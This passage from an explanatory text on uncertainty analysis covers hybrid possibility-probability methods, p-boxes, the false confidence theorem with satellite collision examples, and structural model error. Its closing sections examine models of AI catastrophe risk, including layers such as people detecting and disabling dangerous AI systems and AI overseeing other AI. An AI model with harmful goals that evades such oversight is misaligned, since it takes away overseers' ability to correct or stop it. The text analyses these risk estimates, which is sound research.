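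Dubois and Guyonnet suggest that a decision-maker who wants one number use a weighted average of belief and plausibility, with weights that reflect her caution. Putting two-thirds of the weight on plausibility would give 0.43. They prefer to make this subjective choice at the end, where she can see its effect, rather than choose a subjective probability distribution for damage at the start.

### How the method changed between 2003 and 2006

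Guyonnet and colleagues developed the hybrid method to estimate how much cadmium people absorb from vegetables grown in contaminated soil. They also described it in English in *Hybrid Approach for Addressing Uncertainty in Risk Assessments*. Each random draw produced a possibility distribution for the dose, and the analyst had to summarise thousands of them.

Baudrit, Dubois and Guyonnet (2006), in *Joint propagation and exploitation of probabilistic and possibilistic information in risk assessment*, kept the propagation method but replaced the way its results were summarized. They argued that earlier summaries confused variability with imprecision and so gave overly conservative results. This can happen in the cyberattack example if the analyst merges the three draws into one possibility distribution by taking the lowest and highest loss at each α. Even at α = 1, the merged interval runs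 from $0.1m to $10m, so a loss above $3m has a necessity of 0 and a possibility of 1. Averaging over the draws, as in step 6, preserves the fact that only one draw in three has ten attacks, which the merged distribution loses.

Baudrit and Dubois had used this kind of averaging in their 2005 comparison, which included a former ironworks in the south of France with lead in its soil. A consulting company had proposed cleaning the soil to 300 milligrams of lead per kilogram. They examined whether a child who swallowed some of the soil might still absorb more than the limit of 3.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

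Body weight had a normal distribution with a mean of 17.4 kg. The lead concentration after the cleanup had a triangular possibility distribution from 40 to 500, with its peak at 300. Experts considered it most likely that 50 to 200 milligrams of soil were swallowed a day, and possible that 20 to 300 were. They gave a similar pair of ranges for the contaminated share of the soil swallowed indoors.

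A purely probabilistic calculation with independent factors gave a 30% chance of exceeding the limit. The hybrid method and three alternatives all showed it could be much higher. For a child of average weight with daily exposure, the values that the experts graded as fully possible give a dose anywhere from about 1.3 to 5.9 micrograms, so the evidence doesn't settle whether even a typical child would exceed the limit. Baudrit and Dubois recommended a stricter cleanup target.

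### The hidden dependence assumption

With two or more possibilistic factors, step 2 uses the same α for all of them. This assumes that the experts' ranges are right or wrong together, so if the true damage lies in its 0.8-cut, the true chance of success lies in its 0.8-cut too. Within those cuts, the factors can take any combination of values. Baudrit and Dubois point out that the assumption is about the sources of information, not the factors. It might suit a single expert who is equally reliable on every question.

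The alternative is to draw a separate α for each factor. Suppose there are exactly 100 attempts a year, and the chance of success has a triangular possibility distribution that runs from 0.2% to 5% and peaks at 1%. Damage has the same triangular distribution as before. The table shows the upper limit on the chance of exceeding each of three levels of loss.

| Yearly loss above | One shared α | Independent alphas | Unknown dependence |
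|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 |
| $9m | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| $16m | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

The shared α gives a higher limit for the large losses and a lower one for the small loss, so neither method is always more conservative. Either method can also give a limit that is too low. Suppose the chance of success is uniformly distributed between 1% and 5% and damage between $1m and $5m, which both triangles allow. If the two are independent, the chance of a loss above $2m is 98%, which exceeds the shared-α limit of 90%. If they are perfectly dependent, the chance of a loss above $16m is 25%, about twice the limit from independent alphas.

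With only one possibilistic factor, the two methods agree, so none of this affects the 0.29 and 0.5 in the earlier example.

Hose and Hanss (2019), in *Possibilistic calculus as a conservative counterpart to probabilistic calculus*, proposed a simple correction, which Gray, Hose and colleagues (2021) extend to other kinds of dependence in *Dependent Possibilistic Arithmetic Using Copulas*. The analyst still calculates output intervals with one shared α, but gives them a higher grade. If n factors are independent, the probability that all of them lie in their alpha-cuts is at least (1 − α)ⁿ. If nothing is known about their dependence, it is at least 1 − nα. The grade of the output interval therefore rises from α to

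1 − (1 − α)ⁿ for independent factors

nα, up to a maximum of 1, for unknown dependence

With three factors and α = 0.1, the output interval contains the true loss with a probability of at least 73%, rather than 90%, if the factors are independent, or at least 70% if their dependence is unknown. The correction is safe but can be loose. For independent factors, it raises the upper limit on the probability of a loss above $16m from 0.25 to 0.44, while using independent alphas gives 0.12.

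Baudrit and Dubois also warn against combining factors two at a time when their dependence is unknown. Three factors can't all be perfectly opposed, because if A and C both fall as B rises, then A and C rise and fall together. Combining the factors in pairs doesn't account for this. In one of Baudrit and Dubois's examples, the pairwise method gave an upper limit of 1 for a probability that could be at most 0.75.

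### Comparison with purely probabilistic models

In *Probability and Possibility‐Based Representations of Uncertainty in Fault Tree Analysis*, Flage, Baraldi and colleagues (2013) compared hybrid, purely probabilistic and purely possibilistic calculations for a simple fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. They converted possibilities to probabilities and vice versa so that all three calculations started from the same judgments. They concluded that the right approach depends on the purpose of the analysis, and that possibilistic approaches needed more research before risk analysts could use them in practice. Baraldi and Zio (2008), in *A Combined Monte Carlo and Possibilistic Approach to Uncertainty Propagation in Event Tree Analysis*, made a similar comparison for accident sequences in a nuclear power plant.

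The same comparison for the cyberattack example, with draws of 0.1, 1 and 10 successful attacks, shows what each treatment adds or discards.

| Treatment | Chance of a loss above $3m |
|---|---|
| Damage has a uniform probability distribution | 47% |
| Damage has a triangular probability distribution | 40% |
| Damage triangle converted from possibility to probability | 38% |
| Hybrid | 29% to 50% |
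| Both factors possibilistic | 0 to 100% |

The conversion in the third row picks α at random and then picks a damage value at random from that alpha-cut. This spreads probability evenly within each cut, an assumption the expert never made. In the last row, the three equally likely attack rates all become fully possible, so the calculation discards their probabilities. The hybrid range contains all three precise answers, and its width comes entirely from not knowing the distribution of damage.

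### Possibility distributions with guaranteed coverage

An expert's triangular possibility distribution has no guaranteed coverage, but statisticians can build possibility distributions with guaranteed coverage from data. Martin (2025) reviews the method in *Possibilistic inferential models*. Each candidate value is graded by how often, if that value were true, the data would fit it no better than the actual data do. The measure of fit is the relative likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the candidate value divided by their highest probability under any value.

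Suppose the organisation wants to grade a 5% chance of success against the earlier record of one success in 100 independent attempts. By this measure, the outcomes that fit 5% no better than one success does are zero, one, and eleven or more successes. If the true chance were 5%, these outcomes would have a total probability of 4.9%, so 5% gets a grade of 0.049.

Whatever the true value is, the probability that it receives a possibility grade of α or less is at most α. If the statistical model is right, the 0.1-cut therefore contains the true value in at least 90% of repeated samples, even when the samples are small. A method that graded every value as fully possible would also meet this guarantee, so *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) compares methods that meet it by how much information they extract from the data.

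Martin's case against using ordinary probabilities here rests on the false confidence theorem, which Balch and colleagues proved in 2019. Without real prior information, any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution for an unknown quantity will often give high probability to some false claims. The obvious examples are contrived, such as the claim that the quantity lies outside a tiny interval that happens to contain it, but Martin also simulated 1,000 datasets of 25 points each and found that a standard Bayesian analysis tended to favour a false claim about where a regression line crosses zero. An analyst with prior information, such as attack records from similar organisations, has a stronger case for using a probability distribution.

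The guarantee weakens when an analyst combines several factors. If three independent datasets each give a 0.1-cut for one factor, the interval for their product has a guaranteed coverage of 73%, by the same correction as before. To guarantee 90%, the analyst would need the 0.035-cuts. If one of the three factors comes from an expert instead, its cuts are only as reliable as the expert's judgment, and the product has no guaranteed coverage.

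## Are wide bounds honest or uninformative?

For the cyberattack organisation, the methods so far have produced answers from a single probability to a range of 0 to 100%. Engineers and statisticians have argued for decades about whether such a wide range is the most truthful answer available or a failure to use what people know. They disagree about what a probability means for a quantity that is fixed but unknown, though they agree on most of the mathematics.

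### The case for bounds

Suppose a company has 100 departments, and nobody has any idea what share of the staff in each would click on a phishing link. An analyst gives each share a uniform distribution from 0 to 100% and samples them independently. The average across the departments then has a 90% range of about 45% to 55%, even though she knew nothing about any department. Interval arithmetic would give a range of 0 to 100% for the average.

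Her simulation treated ignorance as random variation, in which high and low values tend to cancel out. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996), in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability*, argued that analysts should use interval analysis for ignorance and probability theory for variability. They didn't think two-loop sampling solved the problem, because it often requires unjustified assumptions. Its outer loop still needs a distribution for every unknown quantity.

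In *A Sampling-Based Computational Strategy for the Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2006) likewise object to replacing an interval with a uniform distribution, because doing so adds a claim about where the value lies. They don't reject probability for epistemic uncertainty, but they want alternatives when there is little information. Dubois and Guyonnet similarly reserved precise distributions for known variability.

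The statistician Peter Walley expressed the distinction in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a coin lands heads. If you know the coin is fair, $50 is a reasonable price at which to buy or sell the ticket. If the coin is bent and you don't know which way, a uniform distribution over its chance of heads also gives $50. Walley's 1991 theory, which *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) summarises, instead lets you name a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, and stay undecided about prices in between. These could be $0 and $100 for the bent coin, while both would be $50 for the fair coin.

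### The case for a single probability

O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, though they don't claim that experts can state their probabilities exactly. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) criticise the usual practice of fitting a convenient curve to a few of an expert's statements, because it forces the expert's beliefs into one family of distributions and ignores the many other distributions that fit. A similar complaint leads other researchers to p-boxes, but O'Hagan and Oakley use a Bayesian method that quantifies the imprecision in what experts say, so the result is still a probability.

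A Bayesian can also represent the difference in what we know about the fair coin and the bent coin, even though a ticket on a single toss has the same price for both. Both coins have a 50% chance of heads on the first toss. If it lands heads, the fair coin's chance of heads on the second toss stays at 50%, while the bent coin's rises to two-thirds under the uniform distribution.

The mistake in the phishing example was arguably assuming the departments were independent. If they share a company culture, the analyst could put a uniform distribution on the company-wide average and let departments vary around it, which would give a 90% range of 5% to 95% for the average. This works well, but only if she notices the shared cause, whereas an interval would have protected her either way.

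Supporters of precise probability often add that anyone whose prices break its rules can lose money for certain, but this doesn't show that buying and selling prices must be equal. Someone who pays $60 for a ticket on heads and $60 for a ticket on tails has spent $120 to win $100, but Walley's theory also forbids prices that guarantee a loss. A person who would pay nothing for either ticket can't lose this way and only misses some good bets.

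The argument from decisions is stronger. Suppose a safeguard costs $1m and would save an organisation $5m if its yearly loss is above $5m, and nothing otherwise. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of such a loss is more than 20%. The organisation will either buy it or not, even if it is undecided about the probability, and bounds of 0 to 50% on that probability don't determine whether it should.

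Bounds can also widen when new information arrives. Suppose a colleague tosses a fair coin and hides it, so your probability of heads is 50%. She also knows whether some obscure claim is true, and your bounds for that claim are 0 to 1. She tells you that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Heads is now as probable as the claim, so your bounds for heads widen to 0 to 1. The reverse message would have widened them just as much. Statisticians call this dilation. A defender of bounds can reply that her message tied the coin to something you know nothing about, but it is uncomfortable that you had to start at 50% even though you could predict that either message would widen your bounds.

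Finally, bounds can leave out what experts know. O'Hagan and Oakley think test problems that supply only intervals don't represent what analysts can realistically learn from experts. An expert who gives limits of $0.2m and $5m for damage usually has some view on whether $1m is more likely than $5m. In the earlier triangle example, knowing that the distribution had a single peak at $1m lowered the upper bound on the chance of damage above $4m to 25%. An analyst who didn't ask about the peak would have reported a valid bound that was much too wide.

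### The Sandia challenge problems

In August 2002, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, held a workshop in Albuquerque where researchers from rival schools tackled the same problems. William Oberkampf and colleagues had set them. Six of the problems use the formula

y = (a + b)^a

and vary what the analyst knows about a and b. In the first, a is between 0.1 and 1, b is between 0 and 1, and there is no other information.

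*Representation and Problem Solving with Distribution Envelope Determination (DEnv)* (Berleant and Zhang, 2004) gives the range of y as 0.69 to 2. The highest value occurs when a and b are both 1, and the lowest when b is 0 and a is about 0.37, which is between a's limits. *From Dissecting Ignorance to Solving Algebraic Problems* (Ayyub, 2002) uses only the limits and gives a range of 0.794 to 2.

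| Method | Range of y | Chance that y is above 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bounds | 0.69 to 2 | 0 to 100% |
| Limits only | 0.79 to 2 | 0 to 100% |
| Uniform and independent a and b | 0.77 to 1.59 (90% range) | 2.5% |

The comparison gives some support to both sides. The 2.5% comes entirely from assumptions that the problem doesn't state, so an engineer who considered values above 1.7 unsafe would be wrong to find it reassuring. But about 8% of the uniform draws fall below 0.794, so even a crude simulation would have exposed the error in the supposedly safe bounds.

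Later problems add several sources that are "equally credible" but give different intervals. In one, a is still between 0.1 and 1, and four sources give intervals for b of 0.6 to 0.8, 0.4 to 0.85, 0.2 to 0.9, and 0 to 1. Berleant and Zhang point out that "equally credible" is ambiguous and that this seriously affects the solutions. For example, the chance that y exceeds 1.85 depends heavily on how the phrase is interpreted.

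| Meaning of "equally credible" | Chance that y is above 1.85 |
|---|---|
| All four sources are right | 0 |
| Each source has a 25% chance of being the one to use | 0 to 50% |
| At least one source is right | 0 to 100% |

Berleant and Zhang chose the second interpretation. The range is widest when the analyst assumes least about the sources, but each of the three answers is correct under its own interpretation. Further calculation can't show which interpretation to use, though asking the sources might.

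Dependence between inputs raised a similar difficulty. In *Propagation of uncertainty through multivariate functions*, Fetz and Oberguggenberger (2004) found that the results depended heavily on the rule for combining the inputs into a joint distribution. *Arithmetic with uncertain numbers* (2004) extended the p-box approach to inputs whose dependence is completely unknown. The workshop's main lesson may be that groups can differ greatly before they choose between probabilities and bounds.

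*Approximate Interval Method for Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation using Polynomial Chaos* (Terejanu, Singla and colleagues, 2011) works through a version with two sources for a and three for b, each of which assigns its weight to one or more intervals. It averages the sources and treats values of y above 1.7 as unsafe. No pair of intervals guarantees an unsafe value, and the pairs that allow one have a total weight of 0.18, so the chance of an unsafe value is between 0 and 18%. Spreading each weight evenly over its interval gives a chance of about 0.7%. An operator who tolerates a 20% risk can accept the system on either calculation, but one who tolerates only 1% can accept it only by relying on the even spread.

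### Satellites and false confidence

*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) describes a case where precise probabilities can mislead in practice. When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, operators estimate the distance between them at that point and compute a probability of collision. Engineers noticed that once the tracking data are bad enough, worse data lower this probability, an effect they call probability dilution.

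Suppose two satellites will collide if their centres come within 10 metres of each other, and the miss distance estimated from tracking data is 50 metres. The standard calculation puts a bell curve around their estimated relative position in the two directions perpendicular to their relative motion. The collision probability is the share of this distribution that lies within the circle of 10-metre radius.

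| Standard deviation of tracking error | Collision probability for an estimated miss of 50 m | Highest probability for any estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.001% | 39% |
| 16 m | 0.2% | 18% |
| 35 m | 1.5% | 4% |
| 200 m | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 1,600 m | 0.002% | 0.002% |

At first, a larger error makes a collision more plausible because the distribution spreads into the circle. After that, the distribution becomes so wide that very little of it lies in any 10-metre circle. The last column assumes that the data put the satellites on a perfect collision course, in which case the probability is

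1 − e^(−R²/2S²)

where R is the 10-metre collision distance and S is the standard deviation. With an error of 100 metres this is 0.5%, so the operator will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues report that errors are usually hundreds of metres.

This result follows because the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to 1. Bad data give little reason to believe in a collision, so nearly all the probability goes to "no collision", even though the data don't support that either. With belief functions, both claims could have low belief.

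Lowering the alarm threshold helps only up to a point. A NASA group treats a collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. For satellites that really are on a head-on course, this threshold triggers an alarm 91% of the time if the error is 100 metres and 65% of the time if it is 200 metres. If the error is above about 337 metres, it never triggers one, because the computed probability can't reach 0.044%.

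Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the false confidence theorem, on which Martin also based his case against ordinary probabilities. Let θ be the true value of a continuous quantity, and suppose a method turns data into a probability density for it. Then for any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set of values A that does not contain θ such that

P(the method gives A a probability of at least 1 − α) ≥ p

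The proof uses a narrow interval centred on the true damage per success. Suppose the density for damage per success almost never rises above 0.5 per million dollars. An interval $0.02m wide then almost always has a probability of at most 1%, so the method almost always gives a probability of at least 99% to the false claim that the damage lies outside it. More data make the density taller, but a narrower interval gives the same result, so the theorem holds for any amount of data.

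### How much does the theorem prove?

A Bayesian can reply that choosing the theorem's false claims requires knowing the truth, which no analyst does, so those claims may not matter to any decision. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether false confidence affects any claim of practical interest. They regard satellites as proof that it sometimes does, because "no collision" is the claim the operator cares about.

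Another Bayesian reply is that the satellite probabilities are right on average. If the true distances between passing satellites are spread evenly over a wide area, as the standard calculation in effect assumes, then about 0.12% of encounters with a computed probability of 0.12% will end in a collision. Balch and colleagues instead calculate how often the method gives a warning when a collision is coming. A method can have accurate probabilities and still miss nearly every collision, because collisions are rare and the data are too poor to identify them.

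Which of these figures matters depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a manoeuvre costs $10,000 and a collision costs $100m. Manoeuvring is then worthwhile when the probability of collision is above 0.01%. With an error of 200 metres, the operator should move the satellite at a computed probability of 0.12%, even though that probability sounds safe. With an error of 1,600 metres, the computed probability never reaches 0.01%, so she should never move the satellite, and every collision will come without warning. A Bayesian would defend this, since dodging every such encounter would cost more than the collisions it prevented, and would advise her to pay for better tracking.

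Balch and colleagues prefer to draw a region of uncertainty around each satellite's estimated position and manoeuvre when the regions overlap. This limits the share of collisions that operators miss, however poor the data, but it causes false alarms. In a simplified version with an error of 200 metres, the operator would have to move whenever the estimated miss distance was less than about 500 metres to avoid 95% of collisions. If distances are spread evenly, that means about 2,600 manoeuvres for every collision avoided.

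The Bayesian defence works best when the starting distribution matches real frequencies. Balch and colleagues acknowledge that one could then treat the result as an ordinary aleatory probability. Satellite operators can check their assumptions against records of past encounters, which the NASA group used to set its thresholds. An organisation with nine numbers from an expert has no comparable records, so it can't defend its estimates as right on average.

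### When does a wide bound settle the question?

Whether a bound is informative depends on the decision. With hard limits, medians and independent factors, the p-box puts the chance of a yearly loss above $5m between 0 and 50%. If the safeguard that saves $5m costs $3m, the chance must be above 60% for it to be worth buying, so the organisation shouldn't buy it and further research would waste money. If the safeguard costs $1m, the threshold is 20%, which falls within the bounds, so they don't determine whether to buy it.

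Even the first verdict depends on assuming independence. Without that assumption the upper bound is 75%, so the 60% threshold also falls inside the bounds. An analyst should therefore compare the threshold with the bounds under the weakest assumptions she can defend, and tell the decision-maker if the answer changes.

When the threshold lies inside the bounds, the organisation can work out which evidence might move them. For example, the expert might be willing to add quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles) at half and twice each middle value, which for damage would be $0.5m and $2m. The organisation could also count its attack attempts.

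| Evidence | Chance of a loss above $5m |
|---|---|
| Hard limits only | 0 to 100% |
| Limits and medians, dependence unknown | 0 to 75% |
| Limits and medians, independent factors | 0 to 50% |
| The same, with quartiles | 2% to 31% |
| The same, with quartiles and a count of 100 attempts | 0 to 19% |
| The same, with quartiles and a count of 200 attempts | 6% to 38% |

The quartiles help a lot but don't settle the decision at a 20% threshold. A count of 100 attempts would settle it by putting the whole range below 20%. If the count were 200, the decision would still be open, and the organisation would have to study the chance of success or the damage next. Counting attempts is probably the best place to start because the organisation only needs its own logs.

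If the organisation has to decide before it can learn more, it needs something besides the bounds. The lognormal model gives a 17% chance of a loss above $5m, which suggests not buying the $1m safeguard. Relying on the 17% is reasonable as long as the organisation reports it with the 0 to 50% bounds and the lognormal assumption behind it. A cautious organisation might buy the safeguard anyway because the upper bound is so far above 20%, and the evidence is consistent with either choice.

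A bound of 0 to 100% is correct when the evidence allows every answer. With only hard limits for the three factors, the loss could always be below $5m or always above it, so any narrower range would need a further assumption. But the same evidence rules out an average yearly loss above $125m, so an organisation that knows only these limits can still settle some questions.

The wide bound stops being correct once relevant data arrive, but some methods fail to narrow it. Suppose an analyst considers every possible prior distribution for an unknown probability and updates each with Bayes' theorem. Her set includes a prior that puts all its weight on 90%, and no number of trials without the event will change it. Her bounds therefore stay wide however much she observes.

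*Accounting for uncertainty in inferences and calculations*, a website that collects newer challenge problems, includes one about estimating the probability of an event that has not occurred in six independent trials. A 95% confidence bound puts the probability between 0 and 39%, because at 39% there would be about a 5% chance of no events in six trials. Bayesian estimates of the chance on the next trial are 12.5% with a uniform prior and 7% with Jeffreys' prior, another common default. After 60 trials without the event, the confidence bound is 0 to 5% and the two estimates are 1.6% and 0.8%. For an operator who can tolerate a 10% risk, only the estimate from Jeffreys' prior would support going ahead after six trials, but after 60 both estimates and the bound would.

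## What if the structure of the model is wrong?

Every method so far assumes the formula is correct and calculates how much uncertainty in the inputs could change the result. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which factors and relations the formula should contain. Widening the input ranges doesn't account for it, because those ranges only cover factors already in the formula.

Suppose the organisation in the cyberattack example depends on a software supplier. Each year there is a 1% chance that criminals break into the supplier and cause the organisation $500m of damage. The criminals don't attack the organisation directly, so its experts don't count this as an attempt, and the simulation, the interval and the p-box all leave it out. Yet this risk adds $5m to the average yearly loss, more than the $4.2m that the lognormal simulation gave for everything else.

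Leaving out a feedback loop can be worse. Suppose each successful attack prompts other criminals to make 50 more attempts, and the experts counted only the first wave. At the middle values, 100 attempts produce one success, which brings 50 more attempts, which bring another 25, and so on, for 200 in total. The average loss doubles to $2m. If the chance of success is 2% or more, each success leads to at least one more on average, and the attacks multiply until something outside the formula stops them. With the same lognormal factors as before, the chance of an average loss above $25m rises from 2.9% to roughly 30%, counting these runaway cases. The supposedly guaranteed maximum of $125m no longer holds either.

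*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives historical examples of calculations that left out an important factor. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, and the true age is more than a hundred times his upper figure. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

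Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model, which estimated when AI would match human abilities, is a milder case of a structural error. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the model left out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043 when Tom Davidson added it. Even 2043 now looks late to the writer. But AI has barely begun to speed up its own development, so the missing feedback can't fully explain why the original forecast looks late.

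### When several teams model the same thing

Giving several teams the same problem is one way to see how much structure matters. From 1988 to 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had eleven teams assess the risks of an ammonia storage plant. About ten years later, seven teams analysed another ammonia facility in the ASSURANCE project. They first used their own methods, then compared results for a common set of accidents to find where they diverged. In both exercises, some estimates of the same risk differed by factors of hundreds or more. The teams had chosen different accidents to analyse, failure data and models of how a gas cloud spreads.

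*Model Uncertainty and Choices Made by Modelers* (Linkov and Burmistrov, 2003) analysed a similar comparison organised by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Several groups predicted how radioactive contamination would pass into fruit. Where the description of the problem was unclear, their first predictions differed by up to seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million. After the groups met to discuss their assumptions, the spread fell to between one and three orders of magnitude, depending on the scenario. Uncertainty in the inputs, propagated by Monte Carlo simulation, accounted for a little over one order of magnitude.

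A single group working alone would have reported its own Monte Carlo range without knowing how the other groups' results differed. The narrower spread at the end is harder to interpret. Discussion corrected some groups' misreadings of the problem, but it can also lead modellers to adopt the same mistake.

### Averaging, comparing and bounding models

Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, recommended treating the choice of model as one more uncertain quantity. The analyst lists several models, gives each a probability of being right, and averages their answers:

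P(X) = P(X | M₁) P(M₁) + P(X | M₂) P(M₂) + …

Suppose the organisation gives its original formula a probability of 80% and the version with follow-up attacks 20%. The chance of an average loss above $25m is then 0.8 × 2.9% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 8%. The organisation can update the two models' probabilities with data, using Bayes' theorem. If the attack logs contain a pattern that is four times as likely under the version with follow-up attacks, the two models become equally probable and the chance of an average loss above $25m rises to about 16%.

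The probabilities have to add up to 1 over the models on the list, and neither formula includes the supplier, so the average gives that pathway no weight. More data won't necessarily help. If every model on the list is wrong, the weights still tend to concentrate on whichever one fits the data best, and the analyst ends up nearly certain of a wrong model.

An analyst can avoid choosing weights by running both models and reporting both answers. In the earlier insurance example, the two formulas lead to the same decision at a threshold of 1% but to different decisions at 5%, so at 5% the organisation should find out whether successful attacks attract others. The analyst can also report the range from 2.9% to 30% as bounds, but readers could easily mistake these bounds over two models for bounds over everything that might happen.

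### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't need a list of alternatives. When a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, that number holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall probability is about a thousand times the report's figure.

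The correction matters most for very small probabilities. In the cyberattack model, the lognormal simulation puts the probability of an average loss above $1bn at about 0.0023%. Suppose the formula has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, and the probability of such a loss would then be 1%. The corrected probability is 0.052%, more than twenty times as high. For a loss above $25m, suppose the probability is 10% if the formula is wrong. The correction then raises the probability only from 2.9% to 3.3%.

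When the estimated probability is moderate, a flaw in the model could just as easily mean that the risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, so correcting a flaw can raise it far more than lower it.

To gauge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The rate of serious errors would be higher, because some never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues also suggest estimating separately the chances that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk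 of a disaster from "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one.

The analysis did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. A flaw in a safety argument therefore doesn't imply a danger, and P(X | not A) can be tiny.

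That term is the weak point of the correction, because nobody has a good way to estimate it. In the one-in-a-billion example, with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the overall probability could be anywhere from about one in a billion to one in a thousand, depending on the term's value. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider. They instead ask how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think anyone who claims it is that low should give a reason.

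Extremely small probabilities look weakest by this test. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that, at a conference, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the overall probability can be that low only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 10^−36.

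Adding a second argument for safety helps more than lowering the probability calculated from the first. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons why black holes at the collider would be harmless: they should evaporate, any that didn't should be unable to shed their electric charge, and any that could swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a one in a thousand chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. If they all depend on the same theory, and it might be mistaken, that chance could be as high as one in a thousand, which is again the Fréchet upper bound.

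### Races and safety layers in models of AI catastrophe

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI are often several per cent or more, so a general allowance for error does little to show whether they are too high or too low. Finding that out requires examining their structure directly.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 model multiplies the probabilities of six steps that must all happen for an AI catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objected that one could instead treat catastrophe as the default and list the things that must go right to prevent it. This choice can greatly change the estimated risk. Six independent steps with a probability of 80% each have a 26% chance of all happening, so the risk is 26% if catastrophe requires all six and 74% if preventing it does.

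A modeller with a background in health economics tested another assumption, that timing doesn't matter. He surveyed people interested in AI risk in 2022 and put their average answers into a model like Carlsmith's, which gave a 9.8% chance of catastrophe from an AI that humans couldn't control. But such a catastrophe can't happen if somebody has already solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, or if another disaster has come first. He therefore added dates from the survey and simulated thousands of times which outcome would come first. He kept the probability of each step at its average so that only the structure changed, and the estimated risk fell to 6.7%.

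The survey's median date for a solution to alignment was 2060, a few years after the median date for catastrophe. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution to come first, and the simulation takes account of them, which a comparison of the medians would not. The 6.7% depends on some strong assumptions, including that a single breakthrough would reduce the risk to zero. Some of the missing 3.1 percentage points went to other disasters, so the chance of a good future rose by less than 3.1 points.

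Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four layers of safety against destruction by AI. Humanity survives if AI hits a technical plateau, if countries ban further research, if powerful AI systems have harmless goals, or if people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

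Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts multiplying the layers' chances of failure but disputes the numbers used. The best way to oversee a powerful AI may be with another AI, which works only if that AI has harmless goals. If half of the promising oversight methods are like this, they are useless once the third layer has failed, so the last layer's chance of failure is 75% and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If other methods depend on a research ban, so that only a third of all the methods can work without either earlier layer, the chance of destruction is 10.4%. Grossi describes the first change as an increase of roughly 33%, but it is an increase of 50%.

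These numbers still come from the principle of indifference, which Grossi acknowledges is controversial, and dividing the methods differently would change them again. His point about unknown layers is stronger. We could add a fifth layer to cover all the ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If that layer has a 50% chance of failure, the risk halves to about 3.1%. If it really contains four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance of failure, the risk is 0.39%. We can't count possibilities that nobody has thought of, so we have no sensible basis for choosing between these figures.

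Grossi also describes a feedback between layers. A frightening accident might lead governments to ban AI research, including research on control. If someone builds a powerful AI anyway, people will be less able to oversee it than if governments had never tried a ban. The formula could still give the right overall risk if the estimate for oversight averages over cases where a ban failed and cases where nobody tried one, but a government couldn't use it to decide whether to try a ban.

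### The AI 2027 timelines dispute

In April 2025, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. An accompanying simulation with many uncertain inputs forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) argued that the forecast depended heavily on the shape of the assumed curve.

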